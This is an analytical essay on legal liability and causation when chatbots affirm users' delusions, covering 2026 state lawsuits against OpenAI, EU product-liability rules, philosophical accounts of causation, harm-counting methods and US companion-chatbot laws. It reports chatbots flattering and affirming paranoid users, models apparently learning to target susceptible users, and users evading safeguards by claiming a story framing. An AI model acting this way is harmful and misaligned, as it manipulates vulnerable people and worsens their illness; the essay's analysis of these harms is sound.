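On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits are separate but coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

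The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As examples of harm, they say ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of manipulating users and making them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

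A state that sues over misleading claims generally has to prove that the company misled consumers, not that the product made a particular person ill. A user's existing illness is therefore largely irrelevant as a defense. Vulnerable users may even strengthen the state's case, because a promise of safety to the general public includes people with psychiatric illnesses unless the company says otherwise. But a state could win without proving that affirming replies cause psychosis, so a victory would be little evidence of how much harm the chatbot had done. The New Mexico verdict against Meta also came in a case that the state brought.

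We would learn even less from a settlement, because no court has to decide what caused the harm. Settlements can still bring in money and new safeguards quickly. Bernard and Hendrix compare the suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta, which were settled in August 2026.

### The European rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive resolves some of these disputes. Member states must apply its rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Chatbots already on the market by then remain under the old rules, although a substantial update may bring one under the new rules.

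The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It does not cover information as such, so developers may argue that a chatbot's reply is information. The EU's highest court accepted a similar argument under the old rules in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A newspaper column seems a poor analogy for a system that composes replies to one person over several months, but national courts will have to decide.

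Under the directive, harm includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, this means damage that is certified by a medical professional, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. A psychotic episode with hospital records would qualify, but ordinary distress would not. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the preamble, can include foreseeable misuse by groups such as children. OpenAI's misuse argument in *Raine* would face difficulties under that test too.

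The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive provides two shortcuts on causation:

- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
- If proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court can presume a defect in the same way.

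The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. The first would probably help the family of a user who harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, because self-harm is what one would expect from that defect. It would help less with a first manic episode after weeks of flattery, since nobody has yet shown that mania typically follows. The second presumption suits that case better, but its "likely" standard still requires some evidence, and a developer could try to rebut the presumption with records of an earlier illness, lost sleep or drug use.

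Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault may reduce or eliminate it. The directive has no comparable rule for a victim's predisposition. An illness is not a fault, so it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability under the fault provision. National law governs how much compensation the victim receives, including any allowance for harm the victim would have suffered anyway, so a susceptible user might receive different amounts in different countries.

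Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if the objective "or the effect" is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that the company meant to cause harm, or wait until somebody has been hurt. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

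It is less clear whether a sycophantic chatbot "exploits" a vulnerability if it flatters everybody and vulnerable users suffer more from it. The ban is a much better fit for the conduct Lines alleges, because he says the chatbot responded to his disability. It would also fit a model that learned in training to single out susceptible users, as the models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues did. The Act takes its definition of disability from another EU law, which refers to long-term impairments, including mental ones. A man who has had bipolar disorder for twenty years would probably qualify, but a student who had his first odd suspicions last month might not, unless he was young enough for the ban to protect him because of his age.

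## When "it only exacerbates" is a valid defence

Whether a chatbot contributed to a harm, how much harm it added and whether the developer was at fault are separate legal questions. A developer that says its chatbot "only exacerbates" an existing illness could be answering any of them. Hudon and Stip suggest that chatbots might "trigger, amplify, or reshape" psychotic experiences in vulnerable people, and a company spokesperson could describe all three as exacerbation. Taken literally, though, the phrase is an admission that the chatbot made the illness worse.

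### Four things a developer might mean

Martin is an invented user with bipolar disorder who has been well for two years. In early March he tells a chatbot that his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot keeps agreeing for two weeks and suggests that they are doing it through his smart electricity meter. On 20 March he enters hospital with mania and delusions. He stays for eight weeks and loses his job.

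Martin's diagnosis, the transcript and the hospital notes are the same in every row of this table. The rows differ only in what would have happened if the chatbot had replied carefully.

| What the developer means | Martin's year with careful replies | Did the affirming replies help cause the harm? | What to count | What the developer answers for, if it was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot only supplied the content | The same episode, on the same day, without the smart meter | No | No added harm | Nothing |
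| The episode was coming anyway | The same episode, in September | Yes | Six months of health | The lost months |
| The chatbot made the episode worse | An episode on the same day, but two weeks in hospital, and he keeps his job | Yes | Six weeks in hospital and the job | The extra damage |
| Martin was already vulnerable | He stays well for decades | Yes, together with his illness | The whole episode | The whole episode |

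If the chatbot only supplied the content of the delusion, the developer did not cause the episode, and its defence is complete. There must be such cases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that smartphones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts, and a better-designed phone would probably not have prevented their illness. To show that Martin's case was similar, the developer would need signs that his episode was under way before the chatbot agreed with anything he said. His sister might, for example, have noticed in February that he had stopped sleeping. The developer would also need some reason to think that the chatbot's two weeks of agreement did not change the course of the illness.

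Content can do harm of its own, however. If Martin tore out the smart meter and got an electric shock, the chatbot would have helped cause that injury even if it had no effect on his mania.

A developer that claims the episode would have happened anyway needs to say when, and a diagnosis can't establish that. In the table, Martin's case is classed as accelerated, and he loses six months of health. If his relapse had otherwise been due in fifteen years, this argument would hardly reduce the harm.

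The "only" in "it only exacerbates" can mislead, because the added harm may be most of the harm. Of Martin's eight weeks in hospital, his illness accounts for two and the chatbot's replies for six. The replies also account for the loss of his job, and so for most of what went wrong that year. If they had led to his death, they would have accounted for almost all of the harm.

The remaining claim, that Martin was already vulnerable, is no defence. He would not have become unwell without bipolar disorder, but careful replies would still have kept him well.

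In a real dispute nobody would know which row was correct. Suppose a psychiatrist who had read all the records put the chances at 15% for content only, 35% for an episode that was coming anyway, 30% for an episode made worse and 20% for an episode that would not have happened for decades. The developer could truthfully say that Martin would probably have fallen ill that year whatever the chatbot said (80%), and his family that the chatbot very probably harmed him (85%). But to deny causation, the developer would need the replies to have made no difference, and the chance of that is only 15%.

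### Excuses that concern fault

A developer whose chatbot did contribute to a user's illness may still have a good excuse.

The company might say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The evidence for this is what it knew on the date of the conversation, including its test results, users' complaints, staff warnings and published research. This defence was much stronger in 2022 than it is now. Even then, a company might have guessed that susceptible people would use its chatbot. Diel and colleagues note that people in their first episode of psychosis often use search engines early on to look into their suspicions, and that chatbots can take the place of search engines.

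*Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) quotes an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré in which someone lights a fire knowing from a reliable forecast that a hurricane will arrive within the hour. The hurricane, however unusual, does not break the link between lighting the fire and the damage. A developer that knows some of its users will be psychotic has a similar forecast for its users as a whole, though not for any particular person.

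Visible distress makes harm to a particular person foreseeable. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability* that a system need not know a user's diagnosis to recognise that the user is asking it to confirm a suspicion. Martin did this every night for two weeks, so the developer could hardly call his reaction unforeseeable. A user who hid his suspicions and asked for help with a business plan at four in the morning would be a harder case, since mania can look like enthusiasm. A system can also raise false alarms, since some people who say that a neighbour is watching them are right. A developer that relies on this defence should therefore be able to show how well its systems recognise such conversations and how often they raise false alarms.

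Another excuse is that no safer design was available at reasonable cost. This is hard to argue in general, because models given the same messages respond differently, but it may be true for a particular date or safeguard. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, by Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson, recommends replies that acknowledge a user's distress without endorsing the belief, offer other explanations and encourage the user to seek help. Carlbring and Andersson consider such a design feasible, but they illustrate it with a short example instead of testing it, so a developer could answer with a trial in which the careful replies drove distressed people away. The developer could also point to the effect on other users. A chatbot that treated every complaint about a neighbour as a symptom would be very irritating, and dangerous for someone with a real stalker.

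A developer may also say that the user defeated its safeguards. To support this, it would need a record of what the user did and how hard the safeguards were to get around. Hart and Honoré thought that a later act breaks the causal link if it is free, deliberate and informed, and exploits the situation the earlier act created. They made an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit. In Lipton's example, a driver who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York City is still a cause of its loss, even though a thief took it. The exception also applies if users routinely get past a safeguard by saying that their question is for a story, and the developer knows this.

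The user's act may not have been free in the relevant sense either. Ms. A urged ChatGPT on when she tried to reach her dead brother through it, but she had hardly slept. A healthy person who spends a weekend breaking a chatbot's safeguards for fun has a much weaker complaint.

The hardest defence to assess is that a behaviour helps some vulnerable users more than it harms others. This may be true of warmth. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to. But a developer who uses this defence has to show that the same behaviour causes both the benefit and the harm.

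Suppose, with invented figures, that a warm chatbot that affirms delusions prevents 250 suicidal crises a year and causes 200 psychotic episodes, while an equally warm chatbot that doesn't affirm them would prevent 230 crises and cause no episodes. Affirming delusions then accounts for only 20 of the prevented crises but all 200 episodes, even though the first chatbot's total benefits and harms look close. Evidence for this defence must therefore come from comparing versions of the chatbot among vulnerable users, and from measuring the benefits as carefully as the harms. Testimonials from grateful users are not enough, because they reflect the whole product rather than the effect of affirming delusions.

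### Why either the illness or the chatbot can look like the culprit

People seldom list all the component causes of an event, and instead pick one and call it "the" cause. According to *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018), Hart and Honoré thought that two principles guide the choice. We prefer abnormal conditions to normal ones, and free, deliberate human acts to other conditions. So we blame a fire on lightning or a dropped cigarette rather than on the oxygen in the air.

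Which condition counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because he has the ulcer every day and parsnips are unusual for him, while his doctor blames the ulcer, because most people can eat parsnips without trouble. Families and developers likewise have different causal fields in mind, so Martin's sister would blame the chatbot and the developer would blame his illness.

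Lipton doubts that abnormality explains these judgements. The ulcer would still explain the indigestion if most people had ulcers, and the parsnips would still explain it if the man ate them at every meal. This seems right, so a developer can't clear its chatbot of blame by showing that it agrees with every user.

Lipton thinks it matters more whether a factor made the outcome likelier. In one example, a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the earlier speeding, the car would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. We don't call the speeding a cause, because it did not make a collision more likely. Similarly, if a long chat made Martin leave home ten minutes late and a bus hit him, nobody would blame the chatbot.

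*Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (Dray, 1986) argues that deciding what is normal can also involve a moral judgement. Where hurricanes are unheard of, people say that a hurricane wrecked the houses, but where they are common, people say that the residents should have prepared. In a famine, a peasant who expects little from the government blames the drought, while officials of an international food authority, who expect governments to store grain, blame the government. Likewise, a person who expects little from chatbot companies will blame Martin's illness, while someone who thinks that a product for the general public should be safe for people with bipolar disorder will see such users as predictable and blame the company for not preparing for them.

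*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment on how rules affect these judgements. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, although both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down a message but has no pens left. Participants agreed that the professor had caused the problem (an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) but disagreed that the assistant had. The professor had broken a rule, but the professor's act was no more unusual than the assistant's and contributed no more to the shortage.

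*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) distinguishes several kinds of norm that affect causal judgement, including what usually happens, what is morally right and what an institution's policies require. These norms can conflict in chatbot cases. Bipolar disorder is uncommon among users but breaks no rule. Affirming replies may be very common, but they break a rule that therapists follow and that the developer may have adopted. People who think about frequency are therefore more likely to see the illness as the cause, while those who think about rules are more likely to see the replies as the cause. Disagreement about the rules also affects causal judgement. In one study, people with different views about abortion gave different answers about what had caused a miscarriage.

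Which cause people name depends on how they think the causes combine. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that people tend to name the abnormal factor when both were necessary, but the normal one when either would have been enough. So two people who name different causes may disagree about whether Martin's illness could have produced the episode alone, which is a question about evidence.

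Hitchcock and Knobe defend the habit of picking one cause, arguing that ordinary causal judgements tend to identify the things worth changing. A student who fails a test after drinking the night before would also have avoided failing if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful to think about the drinking. Their argument is a fair reason to concentrate on the chatbot's replies, since a company can retrain a model and nobody can yet cure bipolar disorder. But it concerns prevention and doesn't show how much harm the replies did.

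Güver and Kneer are less charitable, concluding that the wish to blame someone distorts our view of what they caused. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (2025) reports five experiments in which 2,688 participants judged people to be more of a cause of an accident if they had broken a rule, even when the rule was silly or had nothing to do with the harm. One irrelevant rule required rollerbladers to wear helmets, although the injured person was a pedestrian. If Güver and Kneer are right, jurors might be readier to believe that a chatbot caused a psychotic episode after learning that its developer had broken an unrelated privacy rule, or readier to blame Martin after learning that he had lied about his age when he signed up. The participants were judging short stories, so the effect might be smaller in jurors who have heard weeks of evidence.

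Low expectations can have the opposite effect. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) considers a neighbour who is known to be unreliable and fails to look after someone's flowers. The paper offers a hunch that people would see this neighbour as less of a cause than a usually reliable one who did the same, because the homeowner chose badly, but no less to blame. This suggests caution about warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes. They may lead people to see a user who trusted the chatbot as the cause of the harm, without making the developer's conduct any better.

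Much of the disagreement disappears when people say what they are comparing. In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer imagines a railway switch with three settings. One sends the train down a broken track to disaster, one sends it slowly to the station, and one sends it there fast. Somebody chooses the slow track. Choosing it *rather than* the broken track caused the passengers to arrive, but choosing it *rather than* the fast track only caused them to arrive slowly.

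A developer that compares its chatbot with no chatbot has the broken track in mind, while a family that compares it with a safer chatbot has the fast track in mind. If the chatbot made Martin's episode worse, a full description would be that affirming rather than careful replies caused him to spend eight weeks in hospital rather than two, but did not cause him to fall ill rather than stay well. The developer and the family could both accept this.

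An engineer may say that a bad road caused an accident, while a detective says that the drunk driver caused it and the road didn't. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret these claims. Schaffer argues that both can be true because they involve different comparisons. On the more orthodox view, which David Lewis held, the road and the driver are both causes, and only our reasons for mentioning one or the other vary. On either view, the developer can't refute the family's claim just by calling the illness "the" cause.

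### The strongest arguments for developers

Some of developers' worries are still valid. A breakdown can have dozens of component causes, including a friend's careless remark. Because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, many breakdowns will follow a conversation with one. If a developer had to pay whenever its chatbot was one of the causes, it would in effect be insuring much of the world's mental illness.

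The usual limits on responsibility address much of this, because the developer is responsible only for the extra harm, and only if it was at fault. But someone has to apply these limits to individual cases, and Martin's records are the same in all four rows of the table. Some claims may also be mistaken. In *AI Psychosis? Not So Fast*, the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Michael Halassa speculates that some people may adopt the role of "AI victim" because it is easier to accept than their own vulnerability.

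The worry about unlimited liability is therefore a good reason not to hold a developer liable based only on a diagnosis and an alarming transcript. But it does little to justify leaving the model's replies as they are, since a safer model would protect people even if nobody could tell which people it had protected.

Developers could also object that the same reasoning would condemn novels and religion. Carlbring and Andersson observe that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films and music into their delusions. Halassa compares chatbots to private journals, in which people develop increasingly elaborate theories, and to online forums that reinforce those theories. A sermon about prophets might trigger an episode in a susceptible listener, but hardly anyone would conclude that preachers should avoid the subject.

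The objection is right about causation. If the listener would have stayed well without the sermon, the sermon was a cause of the episode in the same sense that a chatbot's replies can be. But the preacher is not at fault. A preacher can't see which member of a large congregation has stopped sleeping, and has to use the same words for all of them. Leaving the prophets out of the sermon to protect one listener would take them away from everyone. The same reasoning excuses a novelist, who writes the same words for every reader.

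A chatbot replies to Martin individually, so it can be careful with him without changing what anyone else reads. It also endorses his suspicion and adds a new detail about the smart meter, which no novel could do. Halassa, who thinks that chatbots amplify existing vulnerabilities, accepts much of this. He calls them likely "super amplifiers" compared with journals, because they respond to a user's ideas and build on them. He also stresses that they have no intention to mislead. That may be so, but the company that decides how they reply can be careless without intending harm.

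A better religious comparison is a private conversation with a priest. Suppose a parishioner who hasn't slept for days says God has told him to stop taking his lithium, and the priest replies that God is speaking through him. Most believers would blame the priest, and they could do so without blaming religion.

The comparison with books still partly holds. When a chatbot gives much the same essay on surveillance to anyone who asks, its developer is in nearly the same position as a publisher. Religious users also have a legitimate complaint if a chatbot treats ordinary faith as a symptom. Psychiatrists generally don't count a belief as a delusion if it is normal in the person's culture, and developers need a similar rule. They will sometimes get borderline cases wrong, as psychiatrists do.

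The last worry, which Xu and colleagues take seriously, is that protecting a few people burdens everyone. If a developer makes its chatbot cold or evasive with all users, isolated people lose a source of support, and some will move to models that nobody supervises. Coldness can also hurt a person whose distress comes from not being believed. They think restricting only certain groups is no better, because no list of vulnerable groups is complete and people can become vulnerable within months. People may also find being labelled vulnerable insulting, and they soon learn what not to disclose.

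The size of the burden depends on the safeguard. In the invented example where affirming replies reach 60% of susceptible users and 20% of the others, 208,000 people receive them and about 140 have an episode as a result. Replacing all those replies with careful ones would change the answers for about 1,500 people for each episode prevented. Changing the replies only for susceptible users would lower that figure to 100, but about 20 episodes a year would continue among the others. The developer would also have to know who was ill.

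Whether 1,500 people is too many depends on what they lose. A woman loses very little if a chatbot stops telling her that her neighbours are definitely watching her. Even if they are, a careful reply that suggests keeping a record and talking to someone she trusts is more useful. But if the safeguard locked users out of their accounts, 1,500 people would lose access to prevent a single episode, and many of them might reasonably object.

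Xu and colleagues propose that a chatbot should respond to signs of risk in the conversation and relax when those signs disappear, whoever the user is. This makes sense for delusions, because users need a careful reply only when they raise a delusional idea, and most would never notice the safeguard. They accept that it would not be enough for children, because the most important risk to them, a distorted idea of what relationships are like, often doesn't show in the conversation. Their proposal is a framework without a trial, so we don't yet know how many ordinary conversations a chatbot would mistake for dangerous ones.

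## How developers can count these harms and answer for them

To weigh the burden of a safeguard against its benefit, a developer has to know how many people the safeguard would protect. When an episode requires both a user's illness and a chatbot's replies, that number depends on the counting rule. In the invented example, a million users have 596 episodes a year with affirming replies and 298 with careful ones. A developer could count the harm done by affirming replies in three ways:

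| Counting rule | Calculation | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| Count every case that careful replies would have prevented | 596 − 298 | 298 |
| Divide the shared cases by the Shapley rule | (100 + 298) ÷ 2 | 199 |
| Leave out everyone with a prior diagnosis | 298 − 200 | 98 |

### Counting preventable cases

The figure of 298 is the right one for deciding how a chatbot should behave. Every version the developer could release would have the same users with the same illnesses, so the developer should compare how many of them would fall ill with each version.

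The figure compares a year of affirming replies with a year in which the chatbot never gave any. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) point out in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* that "removing" a risk factor in such calculations means imagining a population that never had it. A developer that switched to careful replies halfway through the year would probably prevent fewer than 149 cases, because some users would already be convinced of delusions that the chatbot had affirmed.

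### Dividing cases by the Shapley rule

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what several people achieve together. Applied to disease, the rule starts from a population with none of the causes, introduces them one at a time in every possible order, and averages the number of cases each one adds. Without susceptibility or affirming replies, there would be 100 cases among the million users.

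- If affirming replies come first, they add 100 cases, and susceptibility then adds 396.
- If susceptibility comes first, it adds 198 cases, and affirming replies then add 298.

The averages are 199 cases for affirming replies and 297 for susceptibility. With the 100 cases due to neither, they add up to 596.

The rule splits a total among its causes without counting anything twice, and it treats every cause alike. *Global Disease Burden Attributable to Ambient Air Pollution* uses it to divide a change in deaths between 1990 and 2020 among population growth, ageing, baseline mortality and pollution levels. Treating these causes alike does no harm, because nobody is held responsible for population growth.

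*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility for one person's illness, using the example of a worker with lung cancer who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. Its simplest rule splits responsibility equally when both causes played a part, which for two causes gives the same result as the Shapley rule. For the worker, the simplest rule assigns 52% to smoking, 46% to asbestos and 3% to background risk. In the invented example, where a susceptible user has an episode after receiving affirming replies, the same formula assigns about 25% to the replies and 74% to susceptibility.

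These percentages are less objective than they look, because they depend on which rule the analyst uses and how many causes the analyst lists. When Luo and colleagues try other rules on the same cancer data, the share for asbestos ranges from 30% to 57%, and they leave open which rule is right. If an episode required susceptibility, affirming replies and lost sleep, the replies' share would be a third, or half if the analyst left out sleep. A developer could therefore shrink its share by naming more causes.

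The Shapley rule is also a poor guide to design, because it gives half its weight to an imaginary population in which nobody is susceptible. Suppose a developer is willing to spend $10,000 to prevent an episode, and careful replies would cost $2.5 million a year and prevent 298 episodes. That is about $8,400 per episode, so the developer should adopt them. If it divided the cost by the Shapley figure of 199, it would get about $12,600 and reject them.

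At most, the rule could help divide costs, for instance between two companies whose products both contributed to an illness. It works badly when one of the causes is a predisposition, because there is no defendant to pay that share. The patient or the public would have to pay it, and the vulnerable-victim rule exists largely to prevent that result.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) reports the interaction separately, as in the earlier breakdown of the 596 cases, instead of splitting the shared cases. The shares still add up to 100%, and this is a more honest way to present a full account.

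### Leaving out users with a diagnosis

The 98 are the extra cases among users with no known susceptibility. That number is a useful subtotal, but it leaves out 200 episodes that careful replies would have prevented.

A developer that used this rule would make bad decisions. A safeguard that protected only susceptible users would prevent 200 episodes a year but would have no value under the rule. The count would also fall whenever doctors diagnosed more of the users, even if just as many people became ill. No decision about design, costs or compensation requires using 98 as the total.

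### Harms prevented

The same behaviour that harms some users may help others. In the earlier invented comparison, a warm chatbot that affirmed delusions prevented 250 suicidal crises and caused 200 psychotic episodes a year. It would be misleading for the developer to subtract one number from the other and announce that it had spared 50 people, because the people who became psychotic got nothing in return and a psychotic episode is not interchangeable with a suicidal crisis.

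The developer should publish both numbers before combining them into a net figure. It may eventually have to combine them if it can release only one version, but publishing them first lets everyone see how it weighed one harm against the other.

Netting percentages is worse, because equal percentages can represent very different numbers of cases. *A General Framework for and New Normalization of Attributable Proportion* (Hössjer, Kockum and colleagues, 2016) puts harmful and protective effects on one scale from −1 to 1. Raising psychotic episodes from 100 to 200 scores 0.5, and lowering suicidal crises from 1,000 to 500 scores −0.5. The two changes seem to cancel out, although the second involves five times as many cases. The scale is convenient for comparing the strength of effects, but it can't replace the counts.

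Even the 298 is a net figure. If affirming replies calmed 50 frightened users who would otherwise have had an episode, those replies must have caused 348 episodes in other users. Separate results for susceptible users might reveal this, but only if the users helped and the users harmed were mostly in different groups.

### When the estimate is a range

A real study would give a range instead of a single number, but a range may be enough. Luo and colleagues note that a range settles the question when all of it lies on one side of a threshold. The developer with the $2.5 million safeguard needs to prevent at least 250 episodes, so a range of 260 to 500 would justify the cost.

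A range of 60 to 500 would not settle it. The developer could then introduce the safeguard for randomly chosen users first, which protects some people while narrowing the range. The developer should not treat an uncertain effect as no effect. If the range ran from −20 to 400, the developer could truthfully say it had found no statistically significant harm, but its data would also be compatible with 400 extra episodes a year.

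More data will not remove all the uncertainty, because case counts can't show how many of the episodes would have happened later even without the replies. A developer should therefore report that the replies harmed between 298 and 596 people.

### A reporting procedure

A developer could report these harms in six steps:

1. Name the behaviour and the alternative, for example agreeing that the neighbours are spying on the user, compared with acknowledging the user's fear without agreeing.
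2. Define susceptibility before looking at who fell ill, and report susceptible users separately.
3. Give the absolute risk with each kind of reply, and the number of users.
4. Give the excess cases, with a range for the cases that the replies may have brought forward. Add the healthy time lost if the records allow it.
5. Report harms prevented separately, before calculating any net figure.
6. Repeat all of this after each change to the model, using the same definitions.

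For the invented chatbot, the main results would look like this:

| Invented figures | Susceptible users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Episodes per 1,000 users a year, affirming replies | 20 | 0.2 |
| Episodes per 1,000 users a year, careful replies | 10 | 0.1 |
| Excess cases a year | 200 | 98 |
| Other cases that may have come sooner | 0 to 200 | 0 to 98 |
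| Users who need careful replies for each case prevented | 100 | 10,000 |

Finding out who fell ill is the hard part, since it requires users' permission to link their conversations to medical records. People who are becoming paranoid might refuse or drop out, so the results would probably miss some of the cases that matter most.

Repeating the behavioural tests is much easier. Moore and colleagues have published the code and conversations for *DelusionEval*, so anyone can run it on a new model. They withheld the longer conversations because they could not reliably remove identifying details. Their test also never feeds a model's own replies back into the conversation, so it can't show how one bad reply leads to another. Developers have long conversations of their own, so they could test how a model behaves in them and how one bad reply leads to another.

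### What drug-safety monitoring adds

Trials of a new medicine usually include too few people to reveal rare side effects, so monitoring continues after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug caused it. The FDA looks for reactions that appear unusually often with one drug. It can then check its suspicions against insurance and medical records, which show how many people took the drug. It can also require further studies or new warnings.

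A similar duty for chatbots would stop developers from discarding a report because the user had bipolar disorder. Drug regulators treat predisposition as a reason for more precautions. For example, doctors test patients for a gene variant before prescribing the HIV drug abacavir, because carriers can have a dangerous reaction to it. Hardly anyone would blame that reaction on the variant alone.

The comparison has limits. Unlike a tablet, a chatbot may change within a few months, so each report would need the date and the model version. Most users also have no doctor who knows they use a chatbot and watches for a reaction.

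Voluntary reports of side effects also tend to increase after news coverage. Like the collections of chatbot cases, they can help a developer decide which behaviours to study, but they can't help it estimate the 298.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) was the state's first law on companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

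From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols. The office will post the data online. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the Daily Journal has noted that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

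The number of referrals is nearly useless as a measure of harm. Referrals would double if an operator's system began to catch 80% of suicidal messages instead of 40%, with no change in users' distress, and they would also double if the chatbot made twice as many users suicidal. One user may account for many referrals, and the count leaves out what else the chatbot told that user. The law limits the report to the listed items, so an operator would have to publish the number of users or the rate of harmful replies elsewhere.

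A second California law, SB 1119, goes further for children. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Most of its duties begin in July 2027 and apply to operators that allow children to use their chatbots (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, these operators must assess several risks to children, including severe psychological harm. They must also publish a child safety policy and turn off features such as persistent memory by default.

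According to the law's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the assessment must also summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm, and operators must undergo independent audits. The state attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version described an annual public report on the audits, a public complaints system, and access to anonymised audit data for researchers. The digest of the final law includes none of these. This is a loss, because outsiders could have used the data to check developers' claims.

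By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). All twelve require protocols for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and several extend them to other dangers, such as severe emotional crises or eating disorders. Oregon also requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington and Oregon both require annual reports of the number of referrals, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), so their figures will have the same weaknesses as California's.

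LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York followed in October 2026 with a law that, from January 2027, bars twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including encouragement of self-harm. These laws focus on children and suicide, so an adult whose chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on them might never trigger a required referral.

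### Which figures could feed the procedure

Developers already publish some figures voluntarily. OpenAI reports signs of distress among its users and test scores for its models, and Anthropic has rated Claude's replies in real conversations. Together with the figures that the new laws require, they could supply parts of the procedure:

| Figure | What it could supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
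| OpenAI's weekly rates of distress | A rough number of users who may need careful replies | The chatbot's replies and what happened to the users |
| Anthropic's ratings of conversations | A rough rate of the harmful behaviour | The number of users affected and what happened to them |
| *DelusionEval* scores | A comparison of behaviour before and after a model change | How often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use |
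| Crisis referrals under state laws | A rough check that the referral system is working | The number of users and the rest of the chatbot's replies |
| Risk assessments under Adam's Law | A fresh assessment at each substantial change | Adults, and a public report of the results |

None of these figures gives the risk of an episode under either affirming or careful replies, so they can't be used to calculate an excess count. Regulators could ask for that count. The Federal Trade Commission has already ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers, according to a document from the Oregon Legislature.

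### Protecting everyone or only vulnerable users

A developer can change its chatbot's behaviour for everybody, or try to identify the users most at risk and change it only for them. Suppose a detector in the invented example finds 80% of susceptible users and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and only flagged users receive careful replies.

| Invented figures | Everyone | Flagged users | Susceptible users, perfectly identified |
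|---|---|---|---|
| People who receive careful replies | 1,000,000 | 65,000 | 20,000 |
| Of these, not susceptible | 980,000 | 49,000 | 0 |
| Episodes prevented a year | 298 | 165 | 200 |
| Preventable episodes that remain | 0 | 133 | 98 |

This detector would be rather good by most standards, yet three-quarters of the people it flagged would not be susceptible. With it, 133 preventable episodes would still occur, 40 of them among susceptible users it missed, and even with a perfect detector 98 would still occur.

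How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. Many carriers of the abacavir variant could take the drug safely, but they lose little by taking a different one. A chatbot user loses about as little by getting a careful reply they didn't need, but a false alarm that alerts a relative or brings the police could do serious harm.

Detection also creates a sensitive record. A list of users who probably have bipolar disorder would interest insurers, employers and hackers, and a court might order the developer to hand it over. New York's law requires providers to delete the data they use to verify a user's age. Developers could likewise use signs of mental illness within a conversation and then discard them. But the sixth step of the procedure needs records that last for months, so developers should store those separately and only for users who have agreed.

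Age is easier to handle than illness. Under Adam's Law, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They can often rely on an age signal from the user's phone, but a phone can't reliably signal an emerging psychosis, and few people would want it to. Being under 18 also carries much less stigma than a psychiatric label.

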